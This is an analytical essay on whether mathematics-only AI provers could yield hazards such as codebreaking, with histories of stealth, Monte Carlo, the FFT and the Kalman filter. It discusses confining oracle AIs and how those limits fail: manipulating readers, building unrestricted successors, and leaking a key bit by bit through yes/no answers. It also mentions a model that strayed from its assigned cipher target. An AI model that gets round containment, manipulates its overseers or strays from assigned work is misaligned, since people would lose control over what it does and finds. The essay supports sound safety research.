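The most extreme case would be a program that quickly solved large instances of an NP-complete problem, for example by taking only minutes to solve any 3-SAT puzzle with millions of switches. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for one gives a fast method for everything in NP. Packing, timetabling and many kinds of route planning are also NP-complete.

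Logistics would improve only modestly. A planner could close in on the shortest delivery route by asking whether one under 900 kilometres exists, then one under 850, and so on until the answer was no. But by 2006 specialists had found the shortest tour through 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest, and everyday programs usually get within a few per cent of the best route. Saving those last few per cent would be worth a lot of money but wouldn't change the balance of power between states.

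Designers would gain more, provided a computer can check a design quickly. They could find the smallest circuit that performs a task, or a layout that meets hundreds of requirements at once. This would not work for finding a safe drug, because no quick calculation can show whether a drug is safe.

To search for a proof, a user would ask the program questions such as "Does this theorem have a Lean proof of at most a million symbols?" This is an NP question because Lean can check a proposed proof quickly. If the answer is yes, the user would ask whether such a proof begins with a particular symbol, try others until one gets a yes, and then find each later symbol the same way. This would take thousands to millions of questions, depending on the length of the proof. Fortnow recalls an old joke that anyone who proved P = NP would win all seven million-dollar Millennium Prizes, because the method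 would also solve the other six problems.

Codebreaking would work in a similar way. A compact circuit for AES-128 has roughly 30,000 logic gates. An attacker could write each gate as a few rules, add a known message and its encrypted form, and use the program to find the key. The same program would break public-key schemes, including post-quantum ones, so switching schemes would not protect victims.

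Fortnow now struggles to name real-world uses, other than codebreaking, that would need P = NP. He thinks machine learning is bringing the world closer to what he calls Optiland, where people get most of the benefits of P = NP while cryptography remains secure.

A proof that P equals NP might not provide a practical program for solving NP problems. It might give only an impractical algorithm, such as one that takes n^100 steps, or show that a fast algorithm exists without identifying it. In the second case, a fast algorithm would already be known, because in 1973 Leonid Levin described a procedure that runs every possible program in turn, giving shorter programs more time, and checks each answer they produce. If any fast program for 3-SAT exists, Levin's procedure finds a solution, where there is one, in only a constant factor more steps than that program. For a program 1,000 bits long, though,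 that constant is about 2^1000.

A program could be dangerous even if P does not equal NP. An algorithm that took 2^(n/1000) steps would be exponential, and so consistent with ETH. But on a 30,000-variable description of AES it would take only 2^30 steps, which an ordinary computer could do in about a second. The algorithms that refuted ETH are faster than this one for large enough inputs, but useless at that size. Someone watching for dangerous results should therefore ask how an algorithm performs on real inputs before asking which conjecture it settles.

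### Why the Navier–Stokes proof does not speed up simulation

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. One Millennium Prize problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth under these equations. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had proved that the answer is no. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that a flow can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that some quantity in the equations grows without limit.

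A simpler equation shows how that happens. Suppose a quantity y starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to y². Its value at time t is 1/(1 − t), which is 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and infinite at t = 1. The solution lasts only until t = 1, even though the equation and the starting value look harmless.

Proving that some flow behaves like this gives engineers no faster way to calculate the flow over a wing. They divide the air into small cells and update each cell many times. To capture every eddy, the number of cells must grow roughly as R^(9/4) and the number of updates as R^(3/4), where R is the Reynolds number, which increases with speed and size. The theorem changes neither number, so the total work still grows as R³, and doubling the speed multiplies it by eight. For an airliner's wing, R is in the tens of millions and a full calculation is not feasible, so engineers use approximations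 for the small eddies that need less computation.

Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes the equations as "fatally flawed". They are flawed as a perfect description of fluids, since no real fluid reaches infinite speed. The assumption that a fluid is continuous would fail long before it reached that point, because real fluids are made of molecules. Engineers already stay well within the range where the equations are reliable.

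Faster simulation has come mainly from approximations. In 2023, for example, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, trained on decades of weather records, produced ten-day forecasts in under a minute on a single chip, while conventional programs take hours on a supercomputer. Its designers tested it against real weather but had no theorem guaranteeing its accuracy. Such a result can be valuable to a military or a trading company even if it settles no mathematical question. Similar methods are relevant to weapons design, but the lack of new test data limits them there.

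### How often an algorithmic lead has been exclusive and decisive

The fast Fourier transform, perhaps the most useful algorithm of the twentieth century, was never exclusive for long. It splits a signal into its frequencies in about n log n steps instead of n², which is some 50,000 times fewer for a million measurements. The physicist Richard Garwin encouraged its development, partly because he wanted to detect Soviet nuclear tests from seismic records. James Cooley and John Tukey published it in 1965. Carl Friedrich Gauss had found much the same method around 1805, but he left it unpublished and gained no power from it.

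Linear programming is a way of dividing limited resources among competing uses. Leonid Kantorovich developed it in the Soviet Union in 1939 while working on production plans for a plywood trust, years before George Dantzig did so for the US Air Force, but the Soviet Union largely ignored its lead. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar, at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, announced a new method for large problems. AT&T patented it, kept important details of its programs secret and offered a complete system for $8.9 million. Within two years other researchers had shown that the method was closely related to techniques from the 1960s, and they soon wrote competitive programs.

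The 2026 results were even harder to keep exclusive. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), on 16 October the company's model found, without human input, an algorithm that refutes the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which had stood for 27 years. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model found one the same day, so the lead lasted less than a day.

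The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes proof, and that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge published preprints on related problems. OpenAI denies Buckmaster's account of how its work began, so this is a less clear case of two groups reaching results independently.

Published cases are a biased sample, since a trading company with a better forecasting method has every reason to keep it secret. Even so, none of the known cases clearly gave one side an exclusive and decisive advantage. The large speed-ups spread quickly, and AlphaEvolve's measured savings were small enough for a rival to offset with more machines. The most plausible exception would be an exclusive lead in AI training that compounded. A practical method for solving NP-complete problems would be more powerful, but the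 2026 results provide no evidence that anyone is close to finding one.

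## Mathematics in weapons design

Weapons designers use mathematics to predict how an object will behave before anyone builds it. A good prediction can save years of trial and error, but someone still has to build the object and test it. Mathematics has therefore contributed less to famous weapons than to famous feats of codebreaking.

### Ufimtsev's theory and stealth aircraft

By the early 1970s, Soviet-made air defences were shooting down large numbers of American-made aircraft. *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (Westwick, 2021) recounts that in 1974 the US Air Force and the research agency DARPA set out to cut the distance at which Soviet radars could detect an aircraft by a factor of ten. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, because the signal spreads out on the way to the aircraft and again on the way back. The aircraft therefore had to reflect one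 ten-thousandth (1/10⁴) as much of the signal.

Most of this reduction had to come from the aircraft's shape. A flat panel angled away from the radar reflects most of the signal elsewhere, as a tilted mirror does with light. According to IEEE's *Physical theory of diffraction*, physical optics, the older method of calculating reflections, counted only the uniform electric currents that a radar wave produces on a surface. The currents are different near an edge. Once designers have tilted all the panels away, edges can account for much of the remaining echo, so the older method was least reliable for the shapes they wanted. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Soviet Defence Ministry's main radar institute, worked out a correction for edges and published it in Moscow in 1962.

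The US Air Force translated Ufimtsev's book in 1971, as it did much Soviet technical literature. *History of Stealth Aircraft* (2016) quotes the memoirs of Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's Skunk Works. Rich recalls that Denys Overholser found the method deep in the long, dense text and told him it let them calculate the reflections from a wing's surface and edges and combine them into "an accurate total". Lockheed later built the F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft.

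Rich's story makes Ufimtsev's theory look more decisive than it was. Westwick writes that Lockheed's rival, Northrop, was especially quick to recognise the theory's importance. Yet Northrop lost the contest to build the F-117, partly because it gave aerodynamics experts more say in the design, while Lockheed put its radar experts in charge.

Both companies needed computers to apply the theory to a whole aircraft and to keep such awkward shapes stable in flight. They also relied on outdoor ranges to measure very faint radar echoes, on unpredictable radar-absorbing materials, and on workers who could make parts to unusually fine tolerances. Kelly Johnson, Rich's predecessor, said the Soviets could not have copied Lockheed's earlier SR-71 aircraft even from its blueprints, because they could not work titanium well enough.

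The Soviet Union had the theory and its author, and by 1975 it had learned of the stealth programme from the American trade press. Even so, the United States put the F-117 into service in 1983, and Iraq failed to shoot one down in the 1991 Gulf War. The first Russian or Chinese stealth combat aircraft, China's J-20, entered service in about 2017, so the United States kept a lead of about three decades even though the mathematics was public. From Balloons to Drones' *#BookReview* notes that most new aircraft designs now include some stealth features.

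### Monte Carlo and shock waves

The Monte Carlo method is a way of estimating something by repeated random trials. Summerscales (2023), in *Hitting the Jackpot*, traces it to Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who thought of it in 1946 with the help of a game of solitaire. Calculating the exact chance of winning such a game is hopelessly complicated, but anyone can play 100 games and count the wins. If there are 30, the chance is about 30%, with a typical error of

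√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 percentage points. After 10,000 games the error falls to about half a point, so each extra digit of accuracy takes 100 times as many games. That made the method impractical by hand but well suited to the new electronic computers.

Physicists use random sampling to study how particles pass through matter. A program simulates many particles and selects what happens to each at random, using measured probabilities. John von Neumann and others developed the method, and Los Alamos first used it in work on the hydrogen bomb. Hospitals now use it to plan radiotherapy.

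Simulating more particles cannot correct a bad measurement. If the true probability of an event is 33% and the program uses 30%, a billion particles will give a precise but wrong answer. The wartime physicists had this problem before they had Monte Carlo. *Neutronics Calculation Advances at Los Alamos* (Sood, Forster and colleagues, 2021) describes early predictions that varied widely, partly because the theory was approximate and partly because the nuclear data were uncertain. A group of almost all women did the arithmetic on desk calculators, each passing her result to the next. The laboratory did not receive enough uranium and plutonium to compare the main predictions with experiments until early 1945.

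Von Neumann also worked on shock waves, which are abrupt jumps in pressure that equations for smooth flow cannot describe. His calculations contributed to the wartime bomb project. In 1950 he and Robert Richtmyer openly published a general technique for computing shocks, and astronomers still use versions of it to simulate exploding stars. These calculations also depend on measurements, because no theorem determines how a particular material behaves under extreme pressure.

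The Monte Carlo method was public by 1949, three years before the first full test of a hydrogen bomb. Much of the wartime work leaked even sooner. Klaus Fuchs, whom Sood and colleagues mention as one of the physicists comparing methods of calculation at Los Alamos, was a Soviet spy. The Soviet Union had detailed information from him by 1945 but did not test an atomic bomb until August 1949, largely because it had to find uranium and build the plants to process it. A fast factoring algorithm would require no such materials or plants, so a government that received one from a spy could start using it to break codes right away.

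### The fast Fourier transform and nuclear tests

Like Richard Garwin, John Tukey connected the fast Fourier transform with detecting nuclear tests. According to *Intro FFT*, a university introduction to the subject, he thought of the algorithm at a meeting of President Kennedy's Science Advisory Committee, while members were discussing how to detect Soviet tests with sensors outside the country. The Association of Old Crows' *The Fabulous Fast Fourier Transform* links the discussion to a proposed test ban, which the United States was reluctant to ratify without a way to catch violations. History of Information's *The Cooley-Tukey FFT Algorithm* instead connects Garwin's interest with the SALT arms talks, but these began in 1969, four years after Cooley and Tukey's paper.

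Suppose a sensor records 5, 1, 3 and 7. To measure the strength of each frequency, the slow method combines all four numbers from scratch. The fast method first takes the numbers in pairs. The first and third have a sum of 8 and a difference of 2, and the second and fourth have a sum of 8 and a difference of −6. Subtracting one sum from the other gives 0, so the signal contains none of the fastest oscillation, which reverses at every reading. The differences give the strength of the next slower one, √(2² + 6²), or about 6.3. With longer recordings, the fast method saves work by reusing such intermediate results at every stage.

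An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, while an earthquake makes it slide, so the two usually produce different mixtures of waves. The transform separates the frequencies, but analysts are still collecting the recordings of known events they need to learn which mixtures indicate an explosion. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for American warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada. The agency said it wanted to get better at detecting low-yield nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026).

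Radar operators use the transform too. An echo from a moving aircraft returns at a slightly different frequency from the echo of the ground behind it, so sorting echoes by frequency makes the aircraft easier to detect. The same algorithm helps verify arms control and find the aircraft that stealth designers try to hide. Because Cooley and Tukey published it, every country with suitable sensors and computers could use it, and any lead came from better equipment.

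### The Kalman filter and guidance

In 1960 Rudolf Kalman published a method for combining a prediction with a new measurement according to how reliable each one is. Suppose a spacecraft's computer predicts that it has travelled 10 km past some point, with a typical error of 1 km. A sighting puts the distance at 15 km, with a typical error of 2 km. The filter moves the estimate from the prediction towards the sighting by the fraction

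1² / (1² + 2²) = 1/5

which gives 11 km. The typical error of the new estimate is about 0.9 km, smaller than either of the others. The computer then predicts the next position and repeats the process. It needs to store only the latest estimate and its uncertainty, so even the small computers of the 1960s could run it.

Other electrical engineers had rejected Kalman's work, according to SpaceRef, but Stanley Schmidt, at NASA's Ames Research Center, saw that it could help Apollo astronauts navigate. Schmidt first had to adapt it because Kalman's version assumed simpler equations than those of a flight to the Moon. *Discovery of the Kalman Filter as a Practical Tool* (McGee and Schmidt, 1985) calls the work at Ames the first publicly known application of the filter.

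Ruslan Stratonovich was publishing closely related theory in the Soviet Union at about the same time as Rudolf Kálmán was developing his filter in the United States. NASA's *Theory and Application of Kalman Filtering* recommended the filter to designers of guidance systems. The encyclopedia article *Rudolf E. Kálmán* lists submarines and cruise missiles among the filter's later uses.

The filter reduces random errors but cannot remove a consistent error that its designers do not know about. If an instrument always reads 5 km too far, taking more readings lowers the computer's estimate of its error without correcting the position. An accurate missile therefore needs very good gyroscopes and accelerometers. Governments restrict exports of these instruments, but the filter is described in textbooks.

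### Why codebreaking is different

Ufimtsev's theory and the theorem behind the SIKE attack were both in print for years before somebody saw a use for them. Castryck and Decru needed only days to turn the theorem into an attack, but the stealth programme took nine years to put an aircraft into service, even though the United States had been paying for research on radar scattering since the 1950s.

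A correct and fast enough method of breaking a cipher defeats every copy of it, because the cipher is itself mathematics, whereas a physical object such as an aircraft or a warhead matches its equations only approximately. Better mathematics also speeds up only part of the work of developing a weapon. If development takes ten years and calculation accounts for two of them, instant calculation still leaves eight. During those years, rivals may notice the factories, purchases and test flights and start preparing a response.

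Better calculation would greatly shorten the eight years if it also made prototypes and tests unnecessary, because those take up much of that time. Some people expect this to happen with nuclear weapons.

### Simulation in place of nuclear tests

Losey (2025) reports in *Experts* that the United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the last in September 1992. Since then it has maintained its warheads with computer simulations, inspections of ageing parts and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. When President Trump called in October 2025 for testing to resume, specialists told Losey that full tests were unnecessary. The best evidence that simulation can replace full tests is that the United States has gone more than three decades without one.

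However, simulation has replaced only tests that involve a nuclear explosion. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that the Energy Department already tests weapons "all the time in lots of different ways". Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests under discussion in 2025 would check the other parts of a weapon without a nuclear explosion.

The simulations also benefit from the records of those 1,054 explosions. Losey's experts warned that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and could catch up in nuclear knowledge. That worry would make little sense if they could already get that knowledge from a good enough simulation.

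Past tests are most useful for predicting designs similar to the ones that scientists tested. A simple example shows why. The formulas

x² and x² + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

both give 1, 4 and 9 when x is 1, 2 and 3, so tests at those three values cannot show which is right. At x = 2.5, between the tests, the formulas still nearly agree, giving about 6.3 and 5.9. At x = 6 they give 36 and 96. Someone maintaining an old warhead is mostly working between known points, whereas the designer of a very different one has to go beyond them.

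One can believe both that old warheads do not need explosive tests and that a test ban holds back new ones. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by non-governmental organisations, says the ban impedes new and more advanced designs. Its signatories favour the ban and so have a reason to stress its effects, but the limits of simulation give their claim some support.

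A country does not always need a nuclear test to build a first bomb. The United States had not tested the type of bomb it dropped on Hiroshima, and South Africa later built six bombs without a confirmed nuclear test. Both countries still needed large industrial plants to enrich the uranium.

### AI in the weapons laboratories

AI is now making simulation faster and easier to use. *Topic*, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory page on its machine-learning work, reports that an AI-driven model predicted the success of a fusion experiment days before it took place in December 2022. In the experiment, lasers heated a tiny capsule of fuel until it released more energy than they had delivered. The prediction is impressive partly because no earlier experiment had succeeded, but the model had learned from those experiments as well as from simulations, and researchers still had to run the new one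 to find out whether the model was right.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has since linked language models to its simulation tools, so a scientist can describe a problem in ordinary words and the system sets up the calculation. Nuclear Engineering International's *AI speeds up fusion target design* describes it as a semi-autonomous system that works alongside human designers of fusion experiments. The weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Sandia are helping to develop it. A separate Livermore project applies machine learning to decisions about the warhead stockpile. One of its aims is to make machine learning work better with sparse data.

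In June NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that its laboratories designed with AI and made partly by 3D printing. The agency says developing it was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than with traditional manufacturing. Researchers dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over Utah. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* explains that the vehicle measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. The project is good evidence that AI can shorten engineering work, but not that it can replace tests, because the vehicle was built to carry them out.

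In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, NNSA head Brandon Williams (2026) expects AI to improve warhead designs and speed up production. He also writes that nobody can simply tell an AI to design a nuclear weapon and get anything useful. NNSA's laboratories run a commercial model on isolated computers and have classified data that outsiders lack. Williams has an interest in making the programme sound both powerful and safe, but his account fits the earlier history, in which who could use the mathematics depended on measurements and industry. His account also suggests that better simulation would help established nuclear powers most. The United States is adding to its hardware advantage with two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, which NNSA (2026) announced in July.

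Some arms-control researchers are more worried about newcomers. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) argues that simulation can increasingly replace full-scale tests and that language models may supply practical know-how that once took years to acquire. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2026) also notes that such weapons have relied heavily on human expertise. If both trends continued, a small team might do work that once needed a large one, with fewer tests for others to notice.

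Allison and Herzog measure the contest between hiding a weapons programme and detecting it as

relative advantage = P − D

where P is the ability to evade detection and D is the ability to detect. They start P at 20 and D at 50, so detection begins 30 points ahead. If P rose by 5 points a year and D stayed the same, the two would be level after six years, while a single 10-point improvement in detection would delay that to eight. The starting values are not measurements, and the model does not predict when, or whether, hiding will become easier. It shows why the timing matters: Allison and Herzog expect commercial AI to improve steadily, whereas governments have tended to improve detection in bursts after a crisis.

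Allison and Herzog also cite Montgomery, a more optimistic researcher, who suggests that states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they often have before. They reply that general-purpose AI is different because many people will already know how to use it. That is plausible for calculation and design, but less so for producing uranium or plutonium, which needs plants that are hard to hide. Inspectors have long concentrated on production because the final assembly of a weapon can take place in a small laboratory. If simulation made test explosions rarer, inspectors would depend even more on finding the plants.

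## Whether a system confined to mathematics would produce such results

Better mathematics is of little use to a weapons designer who lacks materials, factories and tests. A codebreaker needs much less beyond the mathematics, but still needs a reason to choose one problem over another, a working program, and encrypted messages to read. A mathematics-only AI could not supply all of these, so whether confining it to mathematics makes it safe depends on how easily someone else could supply the rest.

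### Six steps from a question to harm

The path from a mathematical question to harm has six steps: choosing the problem, finding a result, getting it in a usable form, recognising its use, building a tool and using the tool.

Choosing a problem takes knowledge of the world only if the chooser wants a particular effect. A spy would choose factoring because ministries use RSA, but Gauss called factoring one of the most important problems in arithmetic in 1801, long before anyone used it to protect messages. Programs can choose problems too. In 1996 Graffiti, a program that generates conjectures about networks, posed one that stayed open for 30 years. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which combines a general language model with Lean, has proved it.

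Finding the result takes mathematical skill and usually knowledge of earlier mathematics. It takes no knowledge of people or of what their computers do.

How useful a result is to an attacker depends on its form. Fermat's little theorem implies that if 33 were prime, 2^32 would leave remainder 1 when divided by 33. The remainder is 4, so 33 is not prime. This proof is complete, but it doesn't reveal the factors, 3 and 11. An attacker needs the factors or a method for finding them. Some proofs do contain such a method, because people usually prove that a fast procedure exists by writing one down. The person asking the system can often choose which form to request, without needing any knowledge of the world.

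Recognising a use is different, because it requires knowing what people rely on. A cryptographer could supply that knowledge, and so could a general language model that read a confined prover's output.

Turning a codebreaking method into a tool requires a program that handles real keys and message formats. This is ordinary programming, which people can do themselves or give to a coding model. Using the tool requires intercepted messages or public keys, enough hardware and a motive, which only people or an AI agent acting in the world can provide.

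The table shows who took each step in three cases described earlier.

| Step | HAWK attack | SIKE break | 3SUM algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Anthropic's researchers | Kani, as pure geometry | Theorists, decades earlier |
| Finding the result | Claude Mythos Preview | Kani, then Castryck and Decru | Claude, then Alman and Vassilevska Williams |
| Form of the result | A method for computing a symmetry | A theorem, later an algorithm | An algorithm with enormous constants |
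| Recognising its use | Van Gent and Pulles, in advance | Castryck and Decru, 25 years later | Theorists, but for no practical purpose |
| Building the tool | Claude Mythos Preview | Castryck and Decru | Nobody |
| Using it | Researchers, on test keys | Researchers, on test keys | Nobody |

In the HAWK case, Van Gent and Pulles had recognised how the result could be used before anyone obtained it, so only a question in pure algebra remained. A system with no knowledge of digital signatures could in principle have answered it.

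Kani's theorem is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on confinement. Kani knew about the world, but the theorem contains none of that knowledge, and Kani could not have aimed it at SIKE, which nobody had yet proposed. The theorem became hazardous 14 years later, when Jao and De Feo designed a key exchange that it could be used to break. A system confined to mathematics might likewise prove something harmless that other people's later choices make dangerous.

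### The case that confinement is enough

*Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, states the principle behind confinement, which is that an advanced AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world. A prover that only returns proofs takes no such actions. It is a restricted form of what Bostrom calls an oracle, an AI that acts only by answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg found that even an oracle would be hard to control, partly because it might manipulate the people who read its answers. A formal proof leaves much less room for manipulation than advice in English does, particularly if only a proof checker reads it.

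STEM AI, a 2020 proposal, applies similar reasoning to science and engineering as well as mathematics. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems from these subjects and inspect its internal workings to check that it was not reasoning about anything else. Because the model would have no internal representation of people, it should be far less able to trick them. One known weakness is that a system reasoning only about its permitted subjects could still create another system without that limit.

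The first argument for confinement is that an AI limited to mathematics has no information about possible targets, such as banks, so it can't decide to attack one. If it proves something about factoring, it has no reason to treat that as more important than any other theorem, and it can't tell anyone who might want to buy the result. A dangerous result might go unread among thousands of others.

Most theorems also have no harmful use. AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. One concerns sums of two whole numbers, where the first has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the second has only those digits in base 4. The system proved that such sums make up an arbitrarily small share of the whole numbers below suitably chosen large limits. Nobody could use that result to decrypt a message or design a missile. The other eight results, and the 44 conjectures about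 number sequences that the system also proved, look equally harmless.

The same project also produced a more useful result. Researchers gave the system an optimisation method with the step sizes left blank and asked it to prove that the method would approach its answer at a certain speed. The system found a new schedule of step sizes, along with the proof. The method has no obvious harmful use, but the example weakens the claim that a prover returns theorems and not tools. A prover can fill in whatever a statement leaves blank, including part of an algorithm.

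Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents a dialogue in which Alice keeps adding restrictions to an AI until it can only send a checker proofs of theorems chosen in advance. The checker outputs a single 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys the checker. Bob accepts that this might be safe but calls it useless, because most of the work in his field is thinking up theorems, not proving them. When Alice suggests letting the AI propose theorems, Bob replies that this would give it many ways to influence the design of future AI.

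If, as Bob objects, choosing the right theorem is most of the work, a prover that cannot choose theorems gives its holder less power than it seems to, which makes it safer. This is less reassuring for cryptography than for Bob's field, because cryptographers have already written down the statements that matter and published them as hardness assumptions for others to try to refute.

### What the holder can add

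A confined system with no aims of its own can still be dangerous because of the aims of whoever controls it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom notes that an oracle could give its operator great power and would offer little protection against foolish use. The argument for STEM AI depends on such power. The system's discoveries might give its developers a decisive strategic advantage, which they could use to invest heavily in making other AI safe, but developers with worse intentions would have the same advantage.

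An older dispute is about whether oracles, or question-answering AIs, would need goals. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group page on Bostrom's book, quotes an early reply by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky to people who thought they would not. Yudkowsky answered that an oracle would need goals to decide how to think. If he is right, a powerful enough prover might be dangerous in itself, but whoever holds it can use its results either way.

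Yudkowsky later allowed that a prover might not need such goals. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes him as suggesting that a "shallow mind" might prove a very hard theorem through breadth of memory and depth of search, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He would have been extremely interested in such a system if a machine-readable proof could save the world by itself, but he did not know of a theorem whose proof would do so. A fast factoring algorithm comes close to being a mathematical result that could harm the world by itself. It could change the balance of power between states, although people would still have to run it.

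The post's author then imagines the owner of such a system using it to make large sums of money, and then to run an intelligence agency that would watch for dangerous AI research. For that agency, "the first and most obvious use" would be to attack the most widely used forms of cryptography. The author also expects that careful formal definitions could turn some searches for software flaws into problems in logic. The plan is only a sketch, and its financial part names many industries without working through any of them. But it shows that someone with a benevolent purpose thought of codebreaking as the agency's first use for the system.

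Restricting the system to very short answers doesn't remove the danger either. Someone limited to yes-or-no questions could factor 33 by asking whether it has a factor between 2 and 5 (yes), whether it has one between 2 and 3 (yes), and whether 2 is a factor (no, so 3 is). Each answer halves the range, so about 1,024 answers would reveal the smaller prime in a 2,048-bit RSA key. A comment under Arbital's dialogue makes the same point about searches in general. Alice's design therefore depends on destroying the checker after one answer. No known prover could answer these questions for a real key, since that would amount to factoring it, but one that could would be just as dangerous with one-word answers as with full proofs.

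Even if most theorems are harmless, a system that produces a great many could still produce a hazardous one. If one result in 5,000 were hazardous, a rate chosen only for illustration, a collection of 706 results, the number OpenAI released in October, would have a 13% chance of containing at least one. For 10,000 results the chance would be about 86%. The true rate is unknown and depends heavily on what people ask, since work on hardness assumptions is more likely to lead to attacks than work on Erdős problems. Search is also cheap. Each Erdős problem that AlphaProof Nexus solved cost a few hundred dollars, although it failed on 344 of the 353 it tried.

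After that, the holder's remaining work may take little time. Saarinen programmed and tested a claimed attack on HAWK in two days, and Castryck and Decru took no longer to turn Kani's theorem into an attack on SIKE. If the confined system returns an algorithm and the holder already knows how to use it, confinement adds only a short delay.

### How far general models are evidence

The cryptanalysis of 2026 does not directly show what a confined prover would find, because the systems that did it were not confined. Anthropic's agents began the HAWK work with an extensive review of published papers, then ran computational experiments and wrote a program to test the finished attack. Mathematical papers contain much that no formal library does, such as which approaches failed and which looked promising.

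In the work on AES, the model's knowledge of people was partly a handicap. The cipher's reputation at first made the model less likely to attempt an attack, and even later the researcher had to stop it from switching to a different target. A prover confined to mathematics would have no information about that reputation, so the reputation could not affect its choices. It would still need a way to divide its effort among problems, and that can also lead it to avoid hard ones. NanoProof, a small open prover, spends less of its training on theorems it has never managed to prove.

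AlphaProof, the earlier Google DeepMind system, is closer to a system confined to mathematics. One part proposes a step in Lean, Lean computes what remains to be proved, and a search follows the most promising branches. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it trained on about 80 million formal problems. For a very hard theorem, it also generates many variants and trains on them. It outputs only proofs that Lean has checked. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry together scored 28 out of 42 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one short of a gold medal.

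Even AlphaProof is not fully confined to mathematics. It started from a pre-trained language model, and a general model translated its practice problems from English into Lean. Its questions and outputs were formal, but people's choices about which mathematics is interesting shaped its training.

Tsoukalas and colleagues compared AlphaProof with general models on the nine Erdős problems. AlphaProof alone solved none. The general model Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all nine without AlphaProof's help, in a simple loop where it wrote proofs and corrected them using Lean's error messages. This comparison favours Gemini, because the researchers chose the nine problems after a system built around Gemini had solved them. Smaller general models in the same loop also solved none, so general knowledge was not enough. AlphaProof may therefore have failed because of its size or training, not because it was confined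 to mathematics.

NanoProof is a purer test because it was trained from scratch on mathematical text and Lean code (Kripner and Straka, *NanoProof*, 2026), but it is a much weaker system. It proves 50.8% of a set of competition and undergraduate problems, while Seed-Prover, which is built on a large language model, proves 99.6%. However, NanoProof used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether small provers that rely on search could match large language models with the same amount of computation.

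Systems confined to mathematics were well behind general ones in 2026, and few developers were trying to close the gap. Aarhus University, one of whose mathematicians worked on AlphaProof Nexus, notes that the strongest systems for research mathematics, including those that write formal proofs, typically build on general models. A laboratory that confined its system for safety would have to accept weaker mathematics, at least for now. The weaker mathematics would also reduce the danger, but only until confined systems improved.

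Narrower programs provide better evidence that a confined system can produce usable results. AlphaTensor, which was trained only to play a game, found matrix multiplication methods that ran faster on real chips, and Gohr's network learned from samples alone to recognise the output of a weakened version of the Speck cipher. Neither program had information about what its results were for, but people had set up both problems so that success would be useful. This supports the view that the holder of a system can supply the knowledge of applications that it lacks.

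These programs searched small, well-defined spaces, whereas the HAWK attack combined ideas from several papers. A confined system might be able to combine ideas in this way if the relevant mathematics were in its formal library. Tsoukalas and colleagues found in May that their successes clustered in subjects where Lean's library is mature, including number theory and combinatorics. Much of public-key cryptography comes from number theory, so a confined prover would be strongest in some of the areas that matter for codebreaking.

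### New ideas and old conjectures

If Cook is right that an attack needs a new idea rather than confirmation of an old one, provers confined to mathematics would be safer if they could only settle other people's conjectures. Cook thought that inventing an attack took more creativity than settling a conjecture, and gave this as a reason to doubt that AI laboratories were hiding a way to break public-key encryption. A week later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses in deployed cryptography. They did not describe these as a complete break, so Cook's doubt may still be right, but their models had evidently done more than confirm what everyone believed.

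The distinction works well for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians expected to be true, but it fails for hardness assumptions. Confirming one would require a lower bound, while refuting one normally means finding a fast method that the assumption rules out. Claude could not have helped refute the 3SUM conjecture or the Exponential Time Hypothesis without a new algorithm. If someone asks a prover to settle a hardness assumption either way, a refutation would be an attack, at least in theory.

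Defenders' questions can have the same result. A designer might ask a prover to confirm a lemma in a security proof and get a counterexample instead. AlphaProof, for example, can disprove statements as well as prove them. The flaw that Claude Mythos 5 found in KINDI was a counterexample of this type. It led to a working attack, though not every counterexample does.

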